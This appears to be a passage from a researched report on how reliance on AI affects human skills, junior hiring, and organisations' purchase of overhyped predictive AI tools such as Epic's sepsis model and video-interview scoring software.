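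Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the numbers but describe the change as "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor with a reliable detector may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors got better at anything else.

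In another letter on the same page, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for themselves. That sounds more like a bad habit than a lost ability. Experts with 28 years of practice also seem more likely to pick up a bad habit in three months than to forget what an adenoma looks like. The difference matters to a hospital because a habit may reverse within weeks, whereas a lost ability needs retraining. Nobody tracked the Polish doctors over a longer period without AI.

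A larger and longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. In the rooms without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones neither improved nor got worse. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that this was a single hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so the question remains open, but together they suggest that a quick, large loss of skill is not inevitable.

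### Accountants and pilots

Accountants and pilots have relied on automation for much longer than endoscopists have. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a group of accountants who had used the same automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. The system did not use AI, and a single group cannot show how common such losses are. But the case is closer to true deskilling than the Polish one, because the accountants could no longer do the tasks at all.

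In a reply published beside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study of airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation diminishes manual flying skill. This loss is serious because pilots have to take over when the automation fails, which may be when flying is hardest. As with the accountants, automation replaced nearly all of the pilots' practice for years. Doctors who still do half of their colonoscopies without AI keep far more of their practice.

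### Learners who never gain the skill

Researchers can test the effect on learners more cleanly by giving AI to some people at random. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. Each had about 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill engineers need to review an AI's work. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

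Anthropic's own account groups the engineers by how they used the assistant, based on recordings of their screens.

| How the engineer used the AI | Engineers | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code by hand | 7 | 22 | 65% |
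| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. This suggests that using AI harms learning when people hand over the thinking to it. But the engineers chose their own approach, and the better or more curious ones may have chosen to ask questions. The groups are also very small, and a quiz taken minutes after the task is weak evidence of what people will know a year later.

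An earlier experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), did assign the type of help at random, among nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the tutor. In the exam, which all students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

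(The two seventeens measure different things. The engineers' scores were 17 percentage points lower, about a quarter of the other group's score, whereas the students' were 17% lower in relative terms.)

A school that looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both tools were very successful. An employer can make the same mistake by judging trainees on the work they produce with AI.

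### When AI does teach

Some people learn from AI and keep what they learned, as the support agents seem to have done during outages. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews a study of chess players who trained with computers. Their ratings rose by about 11 points a year, with most of the gain among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to think for themselves. Tournaments also banned computers, so players knew they would have to compete without them.

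The strongest test with professionals came in 2026, when the economist David Autor, whose model of expertise appeared earlier, and six Google researchers gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that lawyers with the tool wrote drafts 0.38 standard deviations better after 90 days. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that those who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better overall. Senior lawyers gained 0.45, enough to move an average lawyer above about two thirds of their peers.

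Three months with AI left the average lawyer better at working without it, the opposite of what happened to the engineers and the students. But the benefit went to lawyers with at least seven years' experience. Juniors had gained the most while using the tool, but showed no average gain without it. More juniors did well than in the comparison group, and more did badly. Autor and his co-authors suspect that the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Google paid for the trial. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished it, so the results could be misleading if those who dropped out differed between the groups.

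In a trial at the University of Minnesota, law students who used AI early on did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers. Experience may therefore matter less than how the learner uses AI.

Yao looked for the same split in years of ordinary practice. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site where nobody enforces a ban on AI, and linked some of them to supervised contests that forbid it. He could not observe AI use directly, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick corrections. Among people who never reached the supervised contests, those who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, a difference of about 6% of the average gain. Among those who did reach them, the link was weak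 or absent, and for recent entrants to the main university contest, a shift towards this style was associated with better team scores. Yao infers that the AI-free qualifying rounds admit people who practise with AI and filter out those who use it in place of practice. This is plausible, but talented people also solve problems at the first attempt without AI.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that deferring to an AI that is usually right is rational in each decision but removes the practice through which people develop expertise. A trainee who checks a tool that is right 95% of the time will find an error in about one case in twenty, and her manager may reasonably question why she checks the other nineteen. Yao cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

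### Not noticing the loss

The endoscopists could hardly have noticed their decline from their own results. Each did an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the second period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of these patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate, but chance alone moves such a count up or down by two or three. To detect a drop this large reliably, a hospital would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies by the same doctor before the AI arrived and 800 after. At 34 every three months, the second 800 alone would take about six years.

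Learners have even less to compare themselves with, because they have never done the work well without AI. Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* describes a junior lawyer who used AI to write a note on whether a claim had been brought too late. The note was confident and well organised, but it relied on cases whose facts differed from the client's in a way that mattered. The junior would probably have noticed this by reading the cases. This is one anecdote, and juniors made such mistakes before AI, but their drafts were less likely to look finished.

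Some experimental evidence suggests the same. In *The Capability Transfer*, people who could withhold judgement on a question did so 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. When people with AI advice were paid for accuracy, they withheld judgement more often, but still far less than people without AI. They had therefore partly kept the ability to recognise what they did not know, but were not using it. The advice was almost always wrong by design, and nobody has tested whether people behave the same way with an AI that is usually right. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when using a chatbot, even after it had misled them.

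However, many workers suspect that they are losing skill. Lenharo cites a 2026 survey in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. An office worker in Seoul told Korea JoongAng Daily that they revise reports until an AI scores them at 95 or more, and then wonder whether they could still write a good one alone. They could test this by writing a report without AI and having someone else mark it. None of the studies reviewed here compared people's perceived skill loss with their actual loss, so it is unclear whether the people who worry are the ones who have lost skill.

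### If AI does the beginners' work, who becomes the next expert?

An organisation can run short of experts even if its current ones keep their skills. Yao describes how, when surgeons began operating through robots, the expert could control the whole procedure from a console, trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Daily Maverick's *AI is shifting the landscape for legal graduates* (2026) raises the same concern about law, where juniors learn partly by proofreading documents. A recruiter interviewed for the article extends this to accounting, auditing, consulting, software and engineering.

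The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a firm hires 40 juniors a year and a quarter of them are senior eight years later, so it gains ten seniors a year. If it hires 32, it will gain eight. If those 32 also learn less, so that only a fifth become senior, it will gain about six. Until then, the firm saves eight salaries a year and its output may look better than ever. Each firm also has a reason to let others train juniors, since it can hire the seniors they produce, but if every firm does this, there will be too few seniors to hire.

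The best-known evidence that firms are already hiring fewer beginners is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll provider. In the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, even after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. In the August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, the gap is 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

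The 19% is the gap between employment of young workers in exposed jobs and the level it would have reached had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. It does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If there were 1,000 of them at the start and employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 10%, keeping pace would have meant 1,100 workers, and a 19% shortfall would leave 891.

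Other studies find that AI has little or no effect on jobs or pay. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) summarises three. Yale's Budget Lab found no meaningful link between an industry's exposure to AI and its layoffs up to August 2025. Danish government records showed essentially no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. A large American survey from January 2026 found slightly higher wages in exposed occupations and no detectable drop in job openings.

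Most of these findings can be true at once. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them reduces its total employment by only about 2%. A firm can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off or changing the pay or hours of those who stay. The finding on job openings is harder to reconcile with a large fall in hiring, although it too covers workers of all ages.

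The cause is also disputed. Retha Beerman of the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr told Daily Maverick that AI may be "a red herring", because British firms had been cutting junior hiring for various economic reasons and clients now do more routine legal work themselves. American employers were also hiring and firing few people in 2026, which hurts newcomers most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen remove much of that effect by comparing young workers in AI-exposed jobs with less exposed young workers. This comparison would not account for a slump that happened to hit AI-exposed industries hardest, though the 2025 version of their study partly does so by allowing for shocks to whole firms. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

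Even a proven fall in junior hiring would not prove a future shortage of experts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) notes that current data show people using the expertise they have, not whether new expertise is forming, so nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding expertise across the population. Firms are also looking for other ways to train people. The Signal lists simulated practice at the accounting firms KPMG and Deloitte, and a six-firm trial of simulated depositions, the interviews under oath that lawyers conduct before a trial. The only results it found were trainee satisfaction ratings, which don't show whether the trainees learned, since the students with the ordinary chatbot might have given similar ratings.

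### When losing a skill matters

People have lost skills to machines many times without much harm. Losing a skill matters when the tool can fail or disappear, when somebody has to judge its output, or when people need the skill to learn or do something else.

How much a tool's absence costs depends on how often it is absent. If AI lowers a doctor's unassisted detection rate by *L* points but adds *G* points whenever it is on, patients as a group do better than before only if

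*share of colonoscopies with AI > L ÷ G.*

If AI raises detection by 8.1 points, as in the randomised trials, it would have to be on for at least 74% of colonoscopies to make up for the 6-point drop in Poland. A clinic that used it every day would then detect more than it did before adopting AI, even if its doctors had lost some skill. But if the AI adds only 2.9 points, the difference in detection between AI days and AI-free days in Poland, no amount of use makes up for the loss. The accounting firm, by contrast, gave up its system, so it needed every skill its staff had forgotten.

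When a person has to judge the AI's output, losing skill makes them worse at catching its mistakes, even if the AI never breaks down. The engineers who let the AI write their code did worst on the questions that a reviewer must answer. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) reports that an American federal judge, Arun Subramanian, raised this problem in September 2026 in a case involving apparently false quotations in a legal brief. He warned that overreliance on AI may stunt young lawyers' development and suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. This reason for keeping a skill is weaker when something other than a person can check the output. An accountant who has forgotten how to add up a column loses little, because the spreadsheet is reliable and the totals have to balance.

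The hardest thing to predict is which skills people need in order to build others. The patent lawyers' results suggest that lawyers must already have some legal judgement to learn from an AI's drafts, and nobody knows how much of that judgement comes from the tedious work that AI now does. AI may also depend on human expertise. The support agents' assistant had learned from the best agents' chats, and Yao notes that future training data depend on people continuing to advance their fields.

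Where none of these conditions holds, losing a skill may do little harm, and preserving it wastes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Anthropic expects that remembering the exact form of a programming command will matter less as AI writes more code. Satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction. For most drivers this means an occasional wrong turn when the phone dies, but a mountain guide needs to keep the skill.

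Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that staff maintain skills worth keeping through scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and that organisations record separately how well staff do with and without it. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points, then for every 100 colonoscopies done on real patients without it, about eight more patients leave with an undetected adenoma. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid that, and a hospital may need only some of its doctors to stay in practice. It is not known how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

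## How do sales claims and buying decisions encourage overreliance?

Whoever chose an AI tool for an organisation probably saw a demonstration and an accuracy figure, and then promised colleagues a saving. If that saving assumes staff will spend thirty seconds on each case, the organisation has decided, before any of them uses the tool, how closely they will check its output.

### What counts as AI snake oil

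Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". The word "cannot" excludes poor tools that better engineers could fix. The definition also excludes tools that work but do harm, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticise for other reasons.

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) mainly criticises predictive AI. It describes generative AI as immature but making real progress, whereas it argues that predictive AI often does not work at all, even though courts, insurers and employers use it for decisions that change people's lives. The main reason it gives is that human behaviour is hard to predict. For example, a risk tool would give the same score to three defendants with the same age, criminal record and family history, even if one is deeply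 remorseful, one is innocent and one is eager to finish the crime.

The book's boldest claim is that predictive AI will probably never work. In Princeton Engineering's interview *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan says, more mildly, that organisations should be sceptical and cautious about using it. The milder claim is easier to defend, because experts seldom beat the formulas that Grove and Meehl reviewed, even though those formulas also gave the same score to people who differed in ways the data did not record.

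Narayanan also told Princeton Alumni Weekly that predictive AI has barely improved in a century and that companies sell old statistical methods as something new. This is a good reason to refuse a high price, but it is little evidence about accuracy. Even Burgess's simple parole score from 1928 was much better than the psychiatrists at predicting who would fail on parole.

### Five ways a prediction goes wrong

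Narayanan and Kapoor give five reasons why predictive AI fails in use, and the first is that an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a college can tutor 100 students. Its software correctly predicts that 100 students have an 80% chance of dropping out because their families are moving away, and that another 100 have a 40% chance because they are failing. If the college tutors the students with the highest risk, it prevents no dropouts. If tutoring halves the risk for failing students, tutoring them would prevent 20. To choose well, the college needed to know whom tutoring would help.

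People also game the system, especially when they do not know how it works and have to guess what it rewards. A proposed American scheme for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whom a model expected to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, so people with failing kidneys would have had a reason not to look after them. Patients and doctors who helped design the scheme noticed the problem, and the planners dropped the proposal.

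Narayanan and Kapoor call the third problem overautomation, in which an organisation lets the software decide and leaves people no good way to challenge it. They describe an 85-year-old American whose insurer used software that predicted she would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On the 17th day she was in severe pain and could not push a walking frame without help, but the insurer stopped paying.

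The fourth reason is that the data behind a tool often describe people unlike those it is used on. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses a risk score that American courts use to help decide whom to hold before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 places, but in some of the courts that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A defendant whose score suggests a 20% risk might really have a risk of about 2%, so a judge who trusts the score will lock up people who pose little danger.

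Finally, predictions can worsen existing inequalities. The American insurer Allstate planned to use predictive AI to set prices in Maryland, and the customers facing steep increases were disproportionately over 62, perhaps because older people are less likely to shop around. Maryland rejected the plan, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, Allstate uses the tool in at least ten other states.

### The case against a whole category

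Wang and her colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, extend this into an argument against "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then making decisions about them based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. One recurring problem was that the software predicted something easier to measure than what the buyer wanted to know.

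| Product | What the buyer wants to know | What the software predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Whether a defendant is dangerous or likely to flee | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child protection) | Whether a child is at risk of mistreatment | Placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years |
| ImpactPro (health care) | How much care a patient needs | How much the patient's care will cost |
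| Upstart (lending) | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |

ImpactPro underestimated the needs of Black patients in America because it used cost as a measure of need. Black patients have had worse access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients.

Wang and colleagues list seven flaws, which overlap with the book's five reasons, and found some evidence of every flaw in each of eight prominent products. But for more than half of the 56 combinations of flaw and product, the evidence was only partial, meaning that it came from a similar product or from their own analysis. They attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. Flaws in eight products also do not prove that every future product will fail. Still, four of the seven flaws (the gap between prediction and decision, the substitute measure, the wrong population and gaming) come from the way people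 build such systems, so a more powerful model would not remove them.

They conclude that anyone who sells or uses such a system for serious decisions should have to show that it avoids these flaws, instead of leaving outsiders to prove harm. They would ask less of a travel agency that predicts who might like a holiday, because it can do little damage. All four later joined a larger group, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers should judge such systems as interventions, by what happens to people after the decision as well as by how well the systems predict.

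### How the sale works

Wang and colleagues found that sellers usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, advertised itself as "Fast. Fair. Flexible." The makers of Velogica, a life-insurance tool, said that people needed to review fewer than 5% of applications.

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a year. Recruiters spend six minutes on each, or 1,000 hours in total, which costs $40,000 at $40 an hour. A vendor offers to score the applications for $10,000 a year, and shows that its scores matched the later performance of employees at other companies. To reassure the employer's lawyers, the vendor adds that a recruiter will make every final decision.

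If recruiters spend 30 seconds confirming each score, their time costs about $3,300 and the employer saves about $26,700. If they spend four and a half minutes, which a real check might take, their time costs $30,000 and the saving disappears. The employer therefore cannot have both the saving and the safeguard that the vendor sold. When the software rejects a good candidate, the vendor can point out that a recruiter approved the rejection.

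Kapoor told Princeton Alumni Weekly that such reviewers are often "just showpieces", who are there to justify buying the tool and have no real power to overrule it. This is the commercial side of Green's objection to human oversight and of Elish's moral crumple zone. The evidence on whether hurried reviewers catch errors is not reassuring either. A tool can still save time if it reliably identifies the easy cases, as AI did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but someone has to test how well it does so.

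### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems. Epic sold a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, and reported that its AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who will develop sepsis than to a random patient who will not, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

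Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, and missed another 1,709 who had it. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, explains why Epic's figure was higher. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of the illness to when a doctor intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected.

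Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had used a definition of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse it of miscalculating. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that customers could see its accuracy measurements on its website for users. But outside researchers and patients could not see them, and customers would also have had to notice that the definition made the model look better than it was. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's models, including ones for missed appointments and readmission, and likewise reports lower and more variable accuracy in outside tests than in Epic's own.

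Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the alert level at each system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it had scored.

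| Health system | AUC | Alert level (0 to 100) | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new model is a large improvement on the original, whose AUC at the same four systems was between 0.65 and 0.84, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were in line with the outside test. Yet a hospital still could not have relied on the AUC. Michigan would have missed more sepsis cases if it had copied Emory's alert level, and 74% to 87% of alerted patients, depending on the site, did not have sepsis.

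The last column counts patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before staff had the blood count that the model needs. With them included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients, not 60%. Doctors may well not need software to recognise people who arrive that ill, but a buyer who reads "60%" would not know that the figure leaves them out. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

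Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, checked the new version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 hospital visits during which the software scored patients but staff saw none of the scores. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. On the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered lactic acid, a blood test for suspected sepsis. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from the doctors' suspicions.

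Epic's sepsis model did not work as advertised, but it could work better and later did, so strictly speaking it was never snake oil. Sepsis is a physical process, and Wang and colleagues distinguish such processes from the social outcomes they think nobody can predict well. It is more worrying that over 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

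### Scoring job candidates from video

Video-interview software is closer to the definition. Some companies claim to judge how warm, open or kind a candidate is from speech and body language in a 30-second clip. Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies have released no verifiable evidence that this works. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports experiments described in a talk by Narayanan, who called the software "an elaborate random-number generator". Adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a candidate's glasses changed the scores radically, even though the video was otherwise the same.

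These experiments show a limit on how well the scores could predict job performance, though they did not test that prediction directly. If candidates' scores on two equivalent videos correlate at only 0.25, and the differences are random, the scores cannot correlate above 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with job performance or anything else. A buyer can check the correlation between equivalent videos cheaply by having 50 volunteers record the same answers twice in different rooms.

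The evidence for some other hiring software is better. Wang and colleagues cite AUCs for HireVue's assessments of 0.68 to 0.81, depending on the industry, which are well above chance. However, HireVue trains its models on people its customers have already hired, so nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Its measure of success also varies, from sales figures to whether a flight attendant stays a year, and someone with high sales can still make colleagues miserable. In 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, a technique it had sold for years, because it had decided that this added too little.

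### What American regulators have punished

Two American regulators have acted against false claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with deceptive marketing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with companies that mislead investors. Misleading investors about AI is known as "AI washing".

| Company and regulator | Claim | What the regulator alleged or found | Outcome |
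|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had not tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000, and no such claims without evidence |
| Evolv (FTC) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects | The claims were unsupported, and the scanners missed weapons in schools | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado (FTC) | It detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% | No such claims without evidence |
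| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC) | They used AI to guide investments | The claims were false or misleading | $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Presto Automation (SEC) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on the vast majority of orders | An order to stop, with no fine |
| Nate (SEC and prosecutors) | AI completed purchases in its shopping app | Workers abroad completed them by hand | Fraud charges against the founder |

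These cases date from 2024 and 2025. The Workado case supports Narayanan, who told Murray's audience that software for catching students who use AI is snake oil. Workado's detector was 53% accurate, which is barely better than tossing a coin if half the texts are AI-written. Presto and Nate sold their products as replacements for workers while people were still doing the work. A customer who believed such a claim would dismiss staff because of an automation rate that did not exist.

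The penalties are small, and the FTC has since become less strict. In December 2025 it withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

Regulators also mostly pursue claims with no evidence behind them, so organisations that buy specialist software have to protect themselves. Epic had evidence, and its figure was accurate by its own definition, so cases like these would not have protected a hospital that bought Epic's first sepsis model.

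### Why organisations buy anyway

Many buyers are under pressure. Narayanan says that companies with hundreds or thousands of applicants per job are desperate for a way to screen them, and AI gives the result a "veneer of authority". Federal agencies judge American hospitals on their sepsis rates, so hospital managers need to be seen doing something about sepsis. If the company that already runs a hospital's records offers a model, switching it on is the easiest response. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

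Fear of missing out adds to this because a manager risks more blame for waiting than for buying. If she buys a poor tool that every competitor has also bought, she can say that nobody knew it was poor. If she waits and the tool turns out to be good, she alone is blamed. It can therefore be sensible for her to buy before the evidence is in, even when that is a bad decision for the organisation. But tools are improving so fast that a company that demands perfect evidence will always be late. A short trial is the cheapest way to get some evidence without a long delay.

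Once an organisation has bought a tool, managers want people to use it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that performance reviews would ask about their use of AI and that teams wanting more people must first show why AI could not do the work. Asking why a team has not tried AI is reasonable, since people often reject good tools, but setting a target for how much they use it is riskier. Suppose AI improves 70 of an employee's 100 tasks and makes the other 30 worse. If she must use AI on 90 tasks to get a good review, she has to use it on at least 20 that it makes worse. Her employer is then requiring overreliance, even though its usage figures will look excellent.

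Software contracts commonly limit what a vendor owes for its mistakes to the fees the customer paid over the past year. In the hiring example, the vendor would owe at most $10,000 if its scores led to a discrimination claim that cost the employer $500,000. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to look for faults, and the employer may know too little about the software to find them.

Some contracts also stop customers from sharing what they find. Database companies have long barred customers from publishing performance tests, using terms called "DeWitt clauses" after a computer scientist whose published results displeased Oracle in the 1980s. Similar terms in contracts for medical or hiring software would make each buyer repeat the same tests, and hospitals without data scientists couldn't learn from the results of those that have them.

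### What a buyer should ask for

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* lists 27 questions drawn from the seven flaws. The cases above suggest a shorter list for organisations that don't want to work through all of them.

- Results on the buyer's own recent cases, from a period when the software ran but staff did not see its output. To estimate what share of sepsis cases a model catches to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 90 cases, or 3,000 patients if 3% develop sepsis.
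- The exact outcome that the software predicts, who decided which cases counted, and which cases the vendor left out.
- Accuracy at the moment when the prediction could still change a decision, before an expert has acted.
- The number of false alarms per correct one, and the staff hours needed to deal with them.
- A comparison with what the organisation does now, and with the simplest formula that uses the same data.
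- A trial in which some staff have the tool and others do not, because accurate software can still leave people's decisions no better.
- A price that includes enough time for review, and a record of how often reviewers overrule the software and are right.
- The right to test the product, publish the results and leave early, and a vendor who accepts some liability for its accuracy claims.

Comparing a product with a simple formula can show that the product is little better. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS, which had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A formula using two of those pieces of information did almost as well. A vendor who refuses most of these requests may still have a good product, but the buyer has no way of knowing.

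### Judged against people, and against newer AI

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, agrees that such tools make mistakes and show bias, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with perfection. Human judges and interviewers are inconsistent and prejudiced too, and somebody has to decide who gets parole or the last intensive-care bed. He adds that people also game human interviewers, as a friend of his did by wearing fake glasses to look older and cleverer. Researchers also found the bias in the software that used cost to estimate patients' needs, and largely removed it by changing what the software predicted, which nobody can do with an interviewer.

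Inzlicht is right to compare software with human judgement, and the evidence since Meehl mostly supports him. Narayanan calls court software "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin" because its accuracy is below 70%, but he doesn't say how accurate judges are. However, Inzlicht's argument supports decision rules in general more than it supports any product. His own example is a list of weighted marks for university applicants, which a department could draw up on paper for free. It also took outside researchers to find the cost problem, which is a reason to give them access.

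Inzlicht is less fair about lotteries. He imagines a parole board drawing names from a hat, though he concedes in a footnote that Narayanan and Kapoor propose a lottery only after an initial selection. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries for scarce things such as college places and research grants, and say they may not suit decisions such as bail. Where a tool can screen out hopeless applicants but cannot rank the plausible ones, a draw among the rest is cheaper than scoring them to two decimal places and does not imply precision the tool lacks.

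A second reply is that AI has changed since the critique, and Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis too. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being a separate intelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) then renamed their newsletter, previously *AI Snake Oil*, and moved away from writing about AI's present failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They also criticise those who defend existing professions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving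 cars that are safer than human drivers.

The 2024 book already treated generative AI as real progress, so this is not a retraction. Still, some of their judgements about it now look outdated. Murray reports Narayanan saying that products in which AI agents browse websites or shop for people were "pretty much dead on arrival". OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks that would take a person hours. Kapoor and colleagues still see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. They plan to repeat that test with newer models, as they should, because any such result may be out of date within months.

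The arguments about decisions have held up better than the forecasts about technology. Even a more capable model cannot learn how rejected applicants would have performed if no employer ever hires them, and a college can correctly predict that a student will leave without knowing what would make her stay. The blanket claim "will likely never work" is much harder to defend, given what formulas achieved decades ago and how much the sepsis model improved. AI that can read a whole case file may also pick up facts that the older tools never recorded.

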